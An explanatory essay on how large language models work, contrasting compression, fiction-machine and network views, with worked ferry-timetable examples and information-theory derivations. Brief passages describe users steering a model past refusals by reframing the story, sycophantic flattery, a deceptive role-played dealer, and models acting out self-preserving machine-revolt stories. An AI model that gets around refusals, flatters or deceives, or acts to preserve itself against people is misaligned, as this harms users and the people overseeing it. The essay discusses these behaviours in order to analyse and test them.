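# Large language models as compressors, as navigators of text, and as stacks of linear maps and nonlinearities

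## What a language model does, and three ways to describe it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to write answers by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text, and repeating the calculation until the answer is complete. People who build and study language models describe them in three main ways. Some treat a model as a compressed form of the text it learned from. Others treat it as a machine for moving through the space of plausible texts. A third group treats it as a long chain of simple arithmetic, in which linear maps (weighted sums) alternate with small nonlinear functions. Each description is correct about something, but they lead to different expectations about what a model will get wrong, and so about what to do about it.

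### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." becomes six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Most English words stay whole, while words in other languages are split more. In Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) university textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

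Now give the model only the first four tokens, "The ferry leaves at". Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To keep the arithmetic small, let only four of them have any chance: "noon" gets 0.5, "dawn" 0.25, "six" 0.125 and "midnight" 0.125. (All the ferry's numbers here are inventions.)

The model reaches these probabilities in two steps. Its network produces a score for each token, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

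$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Scores of 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0 give exponentials of about 4, 2, 1 and 1. These add up to 8, and dividing each by 8 gives the four probabilities above.

The program must still pick one token. Always picking the most probable one produces generic, repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so most systems sample, meaning they draw a token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the ferry example, sampling many times gives "noon" half the time and "midnight" one time in eight. The temperature $\tau$ adjusts these probabilities. At $\tau = 0.5$, "noon" rises to 73% and "midnight" falls to about 5%; at $\tau = 2$, they are 37% and 18%.

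The model then adds the new token to the context and repeats the calculation. If it draws "midnight" as the departure time and that is wrong, every later probability depends on a context that contains the error. The model will probably go on to write a sensible passage about a night crossing, which reads as smoothly as one with the right time.

### Parameters and log loss

The scores depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

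Training works like a guessing game. The model receives real text up to some point and puts probabilities on the next token, and an algorithm compares them with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Its average over a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

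With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. For the ferry sentence the sum might run as follows.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| ferry | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| leaves | 1/16 | 4 |
| at | 1/4 | 2 |
| noon | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 22 bits, or about 3.7 per token. Nearly half of it comes from "ferry", which is an unlikely word when the only text before it is "The". After each batch of text, the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

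The loss is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that half the training sentences that begin "The ferry leaves at" continue with "noon" and half with "dawn". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "noon" 0.9 and "dawn" 0.1 has a low loss on half the sentences and a high loss on the rest, for an average of 1.74 bits. The loss depends on the text and not on the ferry's real timetable, so if a hundred web pages copied an out-of-date timetable, a model that repeats the old time has a lower loss than one that gives the correct time.

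### From base model to assistant

A model fresh from this training is called a base model. It continues text, so it may not answer a question. Given "When does the ferry leave?", it may well continue with "Where can I buy a ticket?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Jurafsky and Martin give a real example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

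Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses, still minimizing log loss but only on the response tokens. In preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as preferred, and training makes that response more probable. The preferred response is not necessarily true. In one of the textbook's examples, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the response that was chosen over a bare "Yes" claims that Americans use the word "smoothie" for all processed food in bottles.

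Reinforcement learning trains a model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely, rather than to reproduce text that somebody wrote. Preference alignment often uses it, as does a further training stage on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses a reward of 1 or 0 for each whole response and describes several ways to train on it. In the Self-Taught Reasoner method, the model generates responses to a set of problems, a filter discards those with reward 0, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token objective.

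For the ferry, that would mean sampling a hundred answers to "When does the ferry leave?", checking each against the timetable, and training on the correct ones. If the ferry leaves at dawn, the probability of "dawn" rises from 0.25 towards 1, however many web pages list noon. So after reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities favour whatever scored well, rather than estimating how web text would continue. This happens even if the score is badly designed.

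Many current systems are also agents. Some of the tokens they generate stand for actions, such as a web search. Another program carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The model is still predicting tokens, but its context can now include the timetable.

### The three views

The compression view describes what training optimises. A good predictor makes a good compressor, because a code can use few bits for probable tokens and many for improbable ones. The ferry sentence has 25 characters and takes 200 bits to store at the usual 8 bits each. Arithmetic coding, a lossless compression method, can use the model's probabilities to store it in about 22 bits, the total log loss in the table, provided that the same model is used to recover it. This is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes standard training as having a "maximum-compression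 objective".

A looser and more famous version of the compression claim is about the parameters themselves. In his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to an image file made with lossy compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, so that only an approximation can be recovered. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, preferred a comparison with orange juice. Randomness is taken out of human writing, as water is taken out of juice, and then randomness is added to get back some version of the original. The lossless claim is a mathematical one about predictions, whereas the lossy claim is about what the parameters retain and needs separate evidence. Both fit base models best, since reinforcement learning optimises a score rather than the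 prediction of text.

The navigation view describes the output. In *The Fiction Machine*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) argue that a language model is best seen as a machine for writing stories, which are internally consistent but may or may not match the world. They picture a collection of every text that a person could read and roughly understand, including those nobody has written yet, and a machine that prints one possible path through it on a paper tape. The user steers by typing the first words. "The ferry leaves at" could open a timetable, a thriller or a school exercise in telling the time. Adding "noon, and the inspector was not on board" rules out the timetables. Nothing in this process separates the remaining texts into true and false. A model's plausible false statement is usually called a hallucination, but Bottou and Schölkopf prefer "confabulation" because, in their view, the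 machine is filling a gap in a story, as it does all the time.

The network view describes how the model computes its output. Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Each layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions (one common kind replaces every negative number with zero). The last layer produces the scores, such as 1.39 for "noon". This fully describes the calculation, so anyone with the weights and enough time could work out the scores by hand without knowing what the words mean. The description applies equally to base models and assistants, because post-training changes the weights but not the form of the calculation.

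The three views can all be true of the same model because they answer different questions. Cognitive scientists have long separated questions about the mind in a similar way. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) borrow three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the parts that carry them out. The compression view belongs to the top level and the network view to the bottom one. The navigation view fits less neatly, because it describes the finished text but not the procedure that produces it. So none of the three views answers the middle-level question of what procedure a particular network uses after training.

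A true description of how a model works does not by itself settle what the model can do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot have some mental capacity because it only does statistics, or linear algebra, or next-token prediction. The same reasoning would imply that a pocket calculator cannot add because it only moves electric charge. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, objects to the word "just" because users want particular tokens, and the fact that a model predicts tokens does not explain which ones they get. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) goes further and argues that knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict what pattern a model's behaviour will show, or why models with different training should differ.

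That last claim is probably too strong as a general rule. Ku and colleagues do derive a prediction from the training objective: a model should do better when the correct output is a common string of words than when it is a rare one, even in tasks such as counting, where this shouldn't matter. But besides the description, the prediction relies on the assumption that habits from next-token training carry over into counting, which could be false. The three views compete when people use them this way to predict what a model will do.

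### One question, three expected failures

Suppose a user asks for the birth year of the ferry's first captain, a real but obscure man with almost nothing written about him online. On the compression view, the model is a lossy copy of its training text, and rare details are the most likely to be lost. We should therefore expect a year typical of captains of his time, and more errors the less often his name appears in the training text. On the navigation view, the question begins a biographical note, and such notes contain years, so we should expect a fluent, specific invention that may change if the wording suggests another kind of story. On the network view, we should expect a year whether or not the weights hold any information about the man, because the model performs the same multiplications either way and always produces a set of probabilities.

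(The most probable continuation could also be "I don't know". Post-training can make it so, and none of the views rules that out.)

A single wrong year is consistent with all three views, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It is more useful to check whether errors vary with the rarity of the name, the phrasing of the question, or some measurable pattern inside the network. The views also lead to different remedies. Someone who thinks in terms of compression might want a larger model or access to the original register. Someone who takes the navigation view might check the model's output separately, and someone who takes the network view might search inside the model for a sign that the fact is missing.

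### Kinds of evidence

A conceptual argument can show that a description is coherent and what would follow if it were right. It is often about an ideal model, and real models may fall short of it in ways that matter. A proof is certain, but only for models that meet its assumptions, so most of the dispute is then about whether real models meet them.

Researchers can measure how small a model can make a file or how much of its training text it can reproduce, but these measurements seldom reveal the causes. To find causes, researchers can intervene inside a network by changing a direction (a pattern of values that stands for some property) and watching what happens to the output. This gives strong evidence about that model on those inputs, and weaker evidence about other models. It also requires the weights, which Ku and colleagues note many leading developers do not release, so outsiders can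 often study only behaviour. Researchers can also run training experiments, in which they change what a model learns from and hold the rest fixed. These experiments can show that a certain kind of text produces a certain behaviour, but they are expensive, so researchers tend to use small models, and the results may not hold at full size.

Records of real use, such as court filings with invented citations, show that a failure happens outside the laboratory. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people report some failures and never notice others. A single case also usually has several possible causes. Surveys measure what people believe about models, so they can reveal which failures users did not expect, but they are not evidence of how the models work.

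## The argument that language models write fiction

The navigation view comes from a literary essay, *Borges and AI* (Bottou and Schölkopf, 2023), which describes language models without the imagery of science fiction. Bottou and Schölkopf think that imagery shapes how both supporters and opponents of AI think about it. They turned instead to the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, whose 1941 stories "The Garden of Forking Paths" and "The Library of Babel" are about a novel that follows every possible plot and a library that seems to hold every possible book. The essay quotes Borges throughout and reports no systematic experiments, but it does contain an argument, whose steps are easy to separate.

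### The tape machine

The argument starts from the introduction's collection of all plausible texts and the paper tape that follows one path through it. The tape begins with a few words. An apparatus picks at random one place in the collection where exactly those words occur and prints the word that comes next there. It then repeats this step with the longer sequence. However long this goes on, the whole sequence on the tape occurs in some plausible text.

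Bottou and Schölkopf call this a perfect language model. To become a chatbot, it needs only a special keyword that works like the send button in a messaging program. When the machine prints the keyword, it is the user's turn to type.

Every new word narrows the set of texts that the tape could still become. Suppose 1,000 texts in the collection begin "The ferry leaves at" and fall into three kinds (the numbers are again invented).

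| Words on the tape | Timetables | Thrillers | School exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry leaves at | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| The ferry leaves at noon | 300 | 60 | 40 |
| The ferry leaves at noon, and | 3 | 30 | 2 |

Thrillers make up 30% of the texts at the start and 15% after "noon". The comma and the "and" then raise their share to 86%, because timetables hardly ever continue that way. The machine will now most likely print a thriller, though no step in the procedure involved looking at a ferry.

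The example works because its collection is finite. With an infinite collection, "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how likely each text is, and the essay doesn't. These probabilities determine whether the machine prints mostly correct timetables or mostly wrong ones, so if truth influences the output, it does so through them. A real model gets its probabilities from the texts that people happened to write and developers happened to collect. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Bottou still lists a more rigorous definition of the machine among the open questions. An earlier version of the abstract, for Bottou's 2024 keynote on the same subject, requires a continuation that makes sense to "a meaningful fraction of the readers", so what counts as plausible also depends on which readers are meant.

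### What training might find

No computer can store the collection. Bottou and Schölkopf compare it with π, whose digits nobody can write out in full but which a computer can approximate. They think a computer can approximate the collection too, because its texts are related to one another.

Bottou and Schölkopf draw on the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued that all English sentences could come from a few basic forms through clearly defined transformations. "The ferry leaves at noon" can become a question, move into the past tense or take a different subject. Bottou and Schölkopf extend this idea to whole texts, where a transformation can rename the characters in a story, change its tone or retell it in another character's voice. In their account, the network learns both the basic forms and the transformations during training. Progress is slow at first and then speeds up like a chain reaction,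 because each similarity leads to others. If two phrases in the training text are alike in a way the model already captures, the sentences around them are probably alike too, perhaps in a way it doesn't capture yet.

A language model would answer questions in the same way. Suppose the training text includes the question "When does the train leave?" and the reply "At six, from platform two." If a user asks when the ferry leaves, the model would replace "platform" with "pier" to match the change from "train" to "ferry", and answer "At six, from pier two." The answer fits the question, but its time and pier number are copied from the reply about the train.

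This is the only part of the essay about how a real network might produce its text, and it is the least secure. Bottou and Schölkopf give no evidence that trained networks contain anything like Harris's transformations, and they say that nobody yet fully understands how models encode the collection. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this part.

### Narrative necessity

The tape machine prints a continuation that fits the text so far, even if that continuation is false. Juliet may be Shakespeare's heroine or a neighbour who is fond of cats, and the right continuation depends on which story is under way. To continue a story well, the machine has to stay consistent with what is true within that story. Bottou and Schölkopf count this as a kind of knowledge, but a different kind from knowing what is true. They conclude that the machine operates by "narrative necessity", their term for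 the constraints a story places on its own continuation, and that truth and intention play no part.

The claim that language models write fiction follows from the navigation view if it means only that a model never checks its words against the world. The stronger claim, that the model's output is no guide to the world, doesn't follow. A pupil who copies from a good classmate never checks the answers either, but will still get most of them right. Much of the disagreement about the navigation view comes from confusing the two claims.

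### What to expect if the argument is right

The most direct consequence is that confabulation is normal operation. The machine borrows facts from its training text, which are not always true, and fills the gaps with inventions, which are not always false. A correct departure time and a wrong one come out of the same process, so there is no separate fault to find and repair. (Some researchers have tried to prove that certain false statements are unavoidable, which is a different claim and needs its own assumptions.)

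Users should also tend to find what they were looking for. In "The Library of Babel", thousands of people leave home to search for their Vindications, books that would justify everything they had ever done. A chatbot gives users something similar with much less effort. If a user writes like a professor correcting a mediocre student, the plausible reply is one a mediocre student would write, which then seems to justify the user's tone. If the user seems to be wondering whether the machine is sentient, the model has plenty of science fiction in its training text to continue from.

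The vindication mechanism is different from flattery. A model may agree with its users because people gave agreeable answers higher scores during post-training, which is one suspected cause of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. The vindication mechanism doesn't depend on such scores, so it should also appear in a base model. It should sometimes make the output worse in ways that please nobody, as when a user's contempt leads the model to produce bad work. Someone could test this by giving a base model the same problem in a respectful setting and in a contemptuous one.

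Borges's story also has Purifiers, who go from room to room condemning books they consider worthless. Bottou and Schölkopf use the name for people who want to cut unwanted stories out of language models. Some of these people believe that certain ideas are too heinous to express even in fiction. A much larger group wants a useful service, such as an automated travel agent that won't book holidays at nonexistent resorts. Both groups rely on post-training, and Bottou and Schölkopf expect both to have trouble. A refusal is one more passage on the tape, and a story can continue from it in many directions. A user can change the story by adding a different setting or motive, and text that training made unlikely can then become likely again. Bottou and Schölkopf's example uses a small open model from 2023, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it would happen with a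 current model.

They suggest that more effective control might require monitoring models while people use them and steering the output towards safer storylines. They object to this on political grounds, because if almost everyone comes to use language models as an aid to thinking, whoever decides what the models write has power over what people think. They doubt that such a power can exist without misuse.

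The last two worries, that steering fails and that it works, are in some tension, but they can both be true if they concern different people. A determined user may get around the steering, while someone who just wants help with a letter never notices it. That would be the worst combination, because the control would mostly affect people doing nothing wrong. The tape machine alone can't show whether this will happen, because it also depends on institutions, including how many companies offer models and whether users can switch.

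As a remedy, *Borges and AI* proposes a separate verification machine that would check the stories against train timetables and other facts that can't be made up. This follows the model of science, where proposing a theory and trying to refute it are distinct activities. Bottou and Schölkopf leave open whether a middle ground exists between the two kinds of machine, or whether alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as people want) could turn one into the other.

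This is good advice for the ferry, because there is a timetable. It is harder to apply to the obscure captain's birth year, where the checker would need the parish register, and harder still to medical or legal advice, where much of what matters is judgement. If the checker is itself a language model with no other source of information, it is a second fiction machine. An agent that looks up the timetable and adds it to its context, though, already seems to occupy some of the middle ground. Its output is still only plausible text, but once the real timetable is in the context, the most plausible continuation is to give the time listed there.

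### Fiction as a tool

Bottou and Schölkopf returned to the argument in *The Fiction Machine*, a 2025 article for SIAM News, the magazine of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. In this article, they treat confabulation as closer to a virtue. They complain in their summary that considerable effort goes into aligning models with people's expectations and chasing hallucinations, while the ability to make up stories is key to intelligence.

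Bottou and Schölkopf use the example of a historical battle. Even someone who knows the facts has to imagine the battle going differently to understand why it went as it did, for instance if the general had made another choice or the weather had been milder. Most readers can't do this from their own experience of war, so they draw on what they have read about battles, including fiction. Bottou and Schölkopf conclude that people are fiction machines too. In a note on the article, they list two additions to the 2023 argument, "the curse of alignment" and "the machine within the machine". They don't explain either one in the note, but the complaint about chasing hallucinations makes their general attitude to alignment clear enough.

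Bottou and Schölkopf are surely right that causal understanding involves imagining alternatives, but a coherent alternative isn't always useful. The story in which the general waits for the fog to lift is useful only if the battle would have gone roughly that way, and it can be satisfying even if it wouldn't have. In explaining their essay, they point out that people once understood the weather through the moods of the gods, and that it took centuries to readjust. The stories about the gods were excellent narratives, but people lacked a way to find out that they were wrong. That is a reason to take the verification machine at least as seriously as the fiction machine.

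Bottou's 2026 abstract is more cautious than either text. It calls the machine an "idealized model" of modern AI systems. The research questions it poses are what the machine can compute, how the machine compares with logic and mathematical reasoning, and whether it could support inferences about our world even though truth in our world does not constrain its output. The practical value of the navigation view depends on the answer to the last question. *More news* (Bottou, 2026) gives a further reason to pursue these questions, which is that the machines can serve as models of intelligence because people know more about how the machines work than about their own cognitive processes.

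### Multiverses, simulators and role play

Similarly, Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described GPT-3 as a "multiverse generator", because sampling repeatedly from the same opening produces a branching tree of stories. They attribute the branching both to the open future and to facts about the present that the passage leaves open, such as whether the hero's mysterious mentor is good or evil. This helps explain what goes wrong with factual questions. A ferry's departure time is already fixed in the world, but if the text doesn't mention it, the model can continue with different times, just as it can make the mentor good or evil.

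In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguishes the model from the characters in its text. Scott Alexander explains the idea on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by saying that the model determines how texts play out as the laws of physics determine how events play out. He retells janus's story of a user who got a dumb answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. On this account, the model was completing a text about the question both times, and a clever reply fit only the second text. A wrong answer may therefore be better evidence about the prompt than about the model's limits.

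The weakness of this explanation is that no answer could count against it if every wrong answer is treated as an accurate portrayal of someone who would get it wrong. Testing the explanation requires predicting which answers will change with the prompt.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, come closer to doing that. They describe a chatbot as playing a part, though more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because many characters are compatible with the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A model asked to do the same has only the text of the game, so each answer just has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply several times, the model should sometimes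 name a different object that also fits all the answers. They acknowledge that this effect goes away if the model can write the object down in hidden notes at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues use the same test of repetition to distinguish kinds of false statements, whereas Bottou and Schölkopf speak only of confabulation. When a model is making something up, regenerating the answer should give widely different versions. When the weights contain wrong or outdated information, the answers should agree. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would keep naming France, the 2018 winners, as champions. A model playing a deceptive character might also be consistent within one conversation, but its statements should vary with what the listener knows. They imagine a dishonest car dealer with one buyer who knows the mileage and another who knows the car's age. The dealer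 has to lie to each about something different, so a tester who plays both buyers in turn can catch the lie.

For the ferry captain, this means asking the model for his birth year twenty times. If the answers range over half a century, the year is probably invented. If the model gives 1851 every time, it is probably drawing on something in its weights, which could still be wrong. Shanahan and colleagues predict these patterns but report no measurements of them. Still, the predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong, unlike most of the claims in *Borges and AI*.

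Bottou and Schölkopf mainly fear that people will let the models think for them, whereas Shanahan and colleagues point out that a role can have real effects once the model playing it can send email or use a bank account. Stories about machines that turn against people to save themselves are common in the training text, and a model that acts out such a story could do as much harm as one that intended the harm.

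### An index, or a tradition

Borges's Library of Babel is mostly gibberish, and its one accurate catalogue is lost among thousands of false ones. A language model could be compared to that missing index, since a reader types the first words of a book and receives the rest. Deckers, Fröbe and colleagues (2023) develop this idea for image generators in *The Infinite Index*, without reference to Borges, and suggest that it would work for any type of document. The prompt is the query, and rewriting the prompt is like refining a search. An ordinary index locates existing documents, whereas this one produces a new document to match the query. It also returns a result for every query, including those for which a traditional search engine would find nothing. This is the problem in the captain example, because the user never sees an empty results page, which would be useful information.

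The comparison also shows how much the model's probabilities shorten an address. Borges's books use an alphabet of 25 symbols. If every string is equally likely, picking out one string of 25 characters, the length of "The ferry leaves at noon.", takes about 116 bits. With the probabilities from the introduction, that sentence takes about 22, because the model ranks plausible text above gibberish. The model doesn't necessarily rank true sentences above false ones, since a sentence with the wrong time could have just as short an address.

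Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk at a workshop on cultural AI, also treats generative AI as information retrieval, but combined with synthesis. He argues that it generates text by formula, that much of human culture is formulaic too (which he thinks is fine), and that formulas are traditions, so generative AI is tradition in mechanical form. He began developing this argument in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), which credits the psychologist Alison Gopnik with the idea that language models are cultural technologies. The economist Brad DeLong took it up with enthusiasm, and in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) he calls the models front-ends to "five millennia of human formula, habit, and tradition".

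Shalizi's account has a lot in common with the tape machine, and he also lists Harris among his references. But tradition is a better word than fiction for much of what models write. Recipes, standard contracts and textbook proofs are all formulas, and people kept many of them because they worked. Shalizi quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who includes "chains of reasoning" in the common stock of intellect, along with signs and symbols. If this is right, we should expect models to be reliable where the tradition is reliable, and to go wrong where a familiar formula doesn't fit the case. Bottou and Schölkopf's description gives no reason to expect this pattern, though it doesn't rule it out.

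### How well the argument stands up

The tape machine thought experiment shows that a machine with no means of checking facts could write flawless prose on any subject. Good prose is therefore not in itself evidence of accuracy, whatever anyone later discovers about real networks. The thought experiment can't show that real networks work like the tape machine, or how often their statements are false. It also can't show whether a network trained only to continue text develops an internal record of which statements are true. The description of the machine doesn't require such a record, but it doesn't exclude one either, because one might help to predict the next word.

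One objection is that the argument concerns a perfect model, whereas real ones learn from finite text with finitely many parameters. They contradict themselves, lose track of characters and make arithmetic mistakes that narrative necessity doesn't require. The best reply is that a perfect model is the most favourable case, so if even unlimited knowledge of plausible text provides no safeguard against falsehood, it would be odd for a poor copy to acquire one through its defects. This reply is persuasive but not conclusive, because a limited model might need less capacity to store one consistent timetable than a hundred conflicting ones. If the consistent one is usually the true one, the model's limits would make its text more likely to be true. The comparison with π doesn't help here, because mathematicians can say how far an approximation of π is from the real value, but nobody can measure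 how far a model is from a collection of texts that still lacks a rigorous definition.

A more serious problem for the fiction label is that true text is often the most plausible text. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model playing a knowledgeable assistant that is asked for the capital of France. "Paris" is the answer that stays in character, because the training text states this fact many times in places where accuracy matters. Reynolds and McDonell found something similar while building their writing tool. At some points in a story, GPT-3 gave over 99% of the probability to a single word, and forcing a branch there would have produced incoherent text. An encyclopedia entry is a kind of story that requires true statements, so the word the story needs can also be the true one.

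Bottou and Schölkopf can reply that the agreement between the output and the world comes from the training text. It holds only when writers covered the subject often and correctly, and when the prompt looks like the start of something factual. The World Cup example shows it failing when the world changes after training. I think this reply successfully defends the narrow claim that the machine never checks whether its text is true, but they have to give up the broad claim that the output is no guide to the world. A more useful claim remains, that accuracy should depend on how well the training text covers the topic and on the kind of text the prompt suggests. The compression view also leads us to expect the effect of coverage, so only the effect of the prompt's framing is distinctive of the navigation view.

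The hardest objection comes from post-training. Bottou and Schölkopf describe it as cutting branches from the garden. That description fits refusals, but it fits reinforcement learning on checkable problems much less well, because there the score depends on whether the answer is right. In the introduction's example, the score came from the ferry's real timetable, so the truth did affect the output through the score. Shanahan and colleagues recognized this difficulty and limited their account to base models. They call the effect of reward training on the role-play picture "unclear" and say that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down.

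There is a good reply to this as well, and it is partly mathematical. Developers often train for reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for a text $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (in its usual form, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then the best possible result of the training is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

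Training multiplies each text's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. In the ferry example, "dawn" started at 0.25. If "dawn" alone earns a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, its probability rises to 0.71. A probability of zero stays zero, so training adds no new texts to the collection. One could therefore say that the trained model is still a tape machine, with different weights on the same stories.

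This excludes very little. The softmax gives every token some probability, however small, so a real model's collection contains every string, including gibberish, just as Borges's library does. When the penalty is weak, the reward almost entirely determines what the model writes. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a continuation that started with one chance in a billion would end up at about 99% if it were the only one to earn the reward. In practice, training would be unlikely to find it, since the model has to produce a text at least once before the text can earn anything. Reward training therefore mostly selects among texts that the base model was already fairly likely to write, which is probably the best defence of the argument that language models write fiction. How far it moves a particular model from the base model depends on the penalty, the reward and the length of training. The further it moves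 the model, the less we can predict about what the model will write from calling it "fiction".

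## What the mathematics says about prediction and compression

Part of the compression view is a theorem, so it has firmer support than the tape machine. The theorem relates the probability a model gives a text to the number of bits needed to store that text. The larger conclusions people often draw from it, for instance about why models generalise or make things up, need further assumptions.

### Why improbable tokens cost more bits

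Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which word comes after "The ferry leaves at", using only 0s and 1s. Both know the four probabilities from the introduction. Two bits per word are enough to distinguish the four words, but a code that gives shorter codewords to more likely words uses fewer bits on average.

| Word | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
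| dawn | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| six | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| midnight | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average length is now 1.75 bits. The receiver can tell where each codeword ends because none of them is the beginning of another, a property that makes the code "prefix-free". The price of this property is a limited supply of short codewords. Once "noon" has the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, so half of all possible strings of bits are gone. A codeword of length $\ell$ uses up a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the strings, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. The best way to divide the supply is to give each word a share equal to its probability, so that $2^{-\ell} = p$, or

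$$\ell = -\log_2 p$$

This is Shannon's code length, named after Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. It equals the log loss in bits. Shannon also proved that no prefix-free code can have an average length below the average of $-\log_2 p$, which is the entropy of the source (1.75 bits in the example).

When a text has several tokens, their probabilities multiply and their code lengths add up. Suppose the text continues with "noon, and", which is three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The whole continuation has a probability of 1/64 and costs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A worse model that gives each of these tokens 1/8 has a probability of 1/512 for the continuation and needs 9 bits. In general,

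$$-\log_2 p(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The left side is the code length of the whole text, and the right side is the total log loss. Dividing both sides by $T$ shows that the average log loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the average number of bits per token. This average is 2 for the better model and 3 for the worse one.

A model with the wrong probabilities uses more bits on average than the entropy. If the four departure times occur with the frequencies in the table but a model gives each of them 1/4, it uses 2 bits per word instead of 1.75. The extra 0.25 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier as a limit on reward training. Training a base model can reduce this excess but not the entropy, which depends only on the text.

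### Arithmetic coding

Separate codewords waste space when the probabilities aren't 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A token with a probability of 0.9 should cost 0.15 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding gets around this by turning the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. For "noon, and", it works like this:

1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in alphabetical order, giving each a width equal to its probability. "Dawn" gets 0 to 1/4, "midnight" gets 1/4 to 3/8, "noon" gets 3/8 to 7/8, and "six" gets the rest. The sender keeps the interval for "noon".
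2. The model now calculates new probabilities with "noon" in the context, and the sender divides the kept interval in the same way. The comma sorts before any word and has a probability of 1/4, so the interval shrinks to 3/8 to 1/2.
3. Suppose the tokens that sort before "and" have a quarter of the probability between them. "And" gets the next eighth of the interval, which runs from 26/64 to 27/64.

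The width of the last interval is 1/64, the product of the three probabilities. The sender can now transmit 26/64, which is 0.011010 in binary, as the six bits 011010. The receiver uses the same model to make the same divisions. Since 26/64 lies between 3/8 and 7/8, the first token must be "noon", and the receiver continues from there. (The receiver also has to know when to stop, so the message needs a known length or an end token.)

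The edges of this interval happen to be exact sixty-fourths. Usually they aren't, and the sender needs up to two extra bits for the whole text, rather than for each token, to pick a number safely inside the interval. The ferry sentence has a log loss of 22 bits, so it needs at most 24, and a book with a log loss of a million bits needs at most 1,000,002. Delétang and colleagues note that the limited precision of real computers adds a negligible amount.

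These totals leave out the model, which the receiver must already have. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, far more than the 178 bits it saves on the ferry sentence. A fair total can include the model in two ways. A two-part code adds the size of the parameters to the size of the message. With online coding, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program, and both train on each batch of text after the receiver has decoded it. Their networks stay identical, so the sender never transmits a parameter. The total is then the size of the training program plus the log loss on each batch, measured before the networks train on it.

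### From compressors back to predictors

The calculation above turns a predictor into a compressor. The obvious way to do the reverse is to compress the text so far, then compress it again with each possible next token added. A token that adds $k$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-k}$, so the tokens that add the fewest bits are treated as the most probable.

Delétang and colleagues tried this with gzip, a common file compressor, and with Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. They gave each the left half of every row of pixels in a photograph and generated the right half one step at a time. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's output was much noisier.

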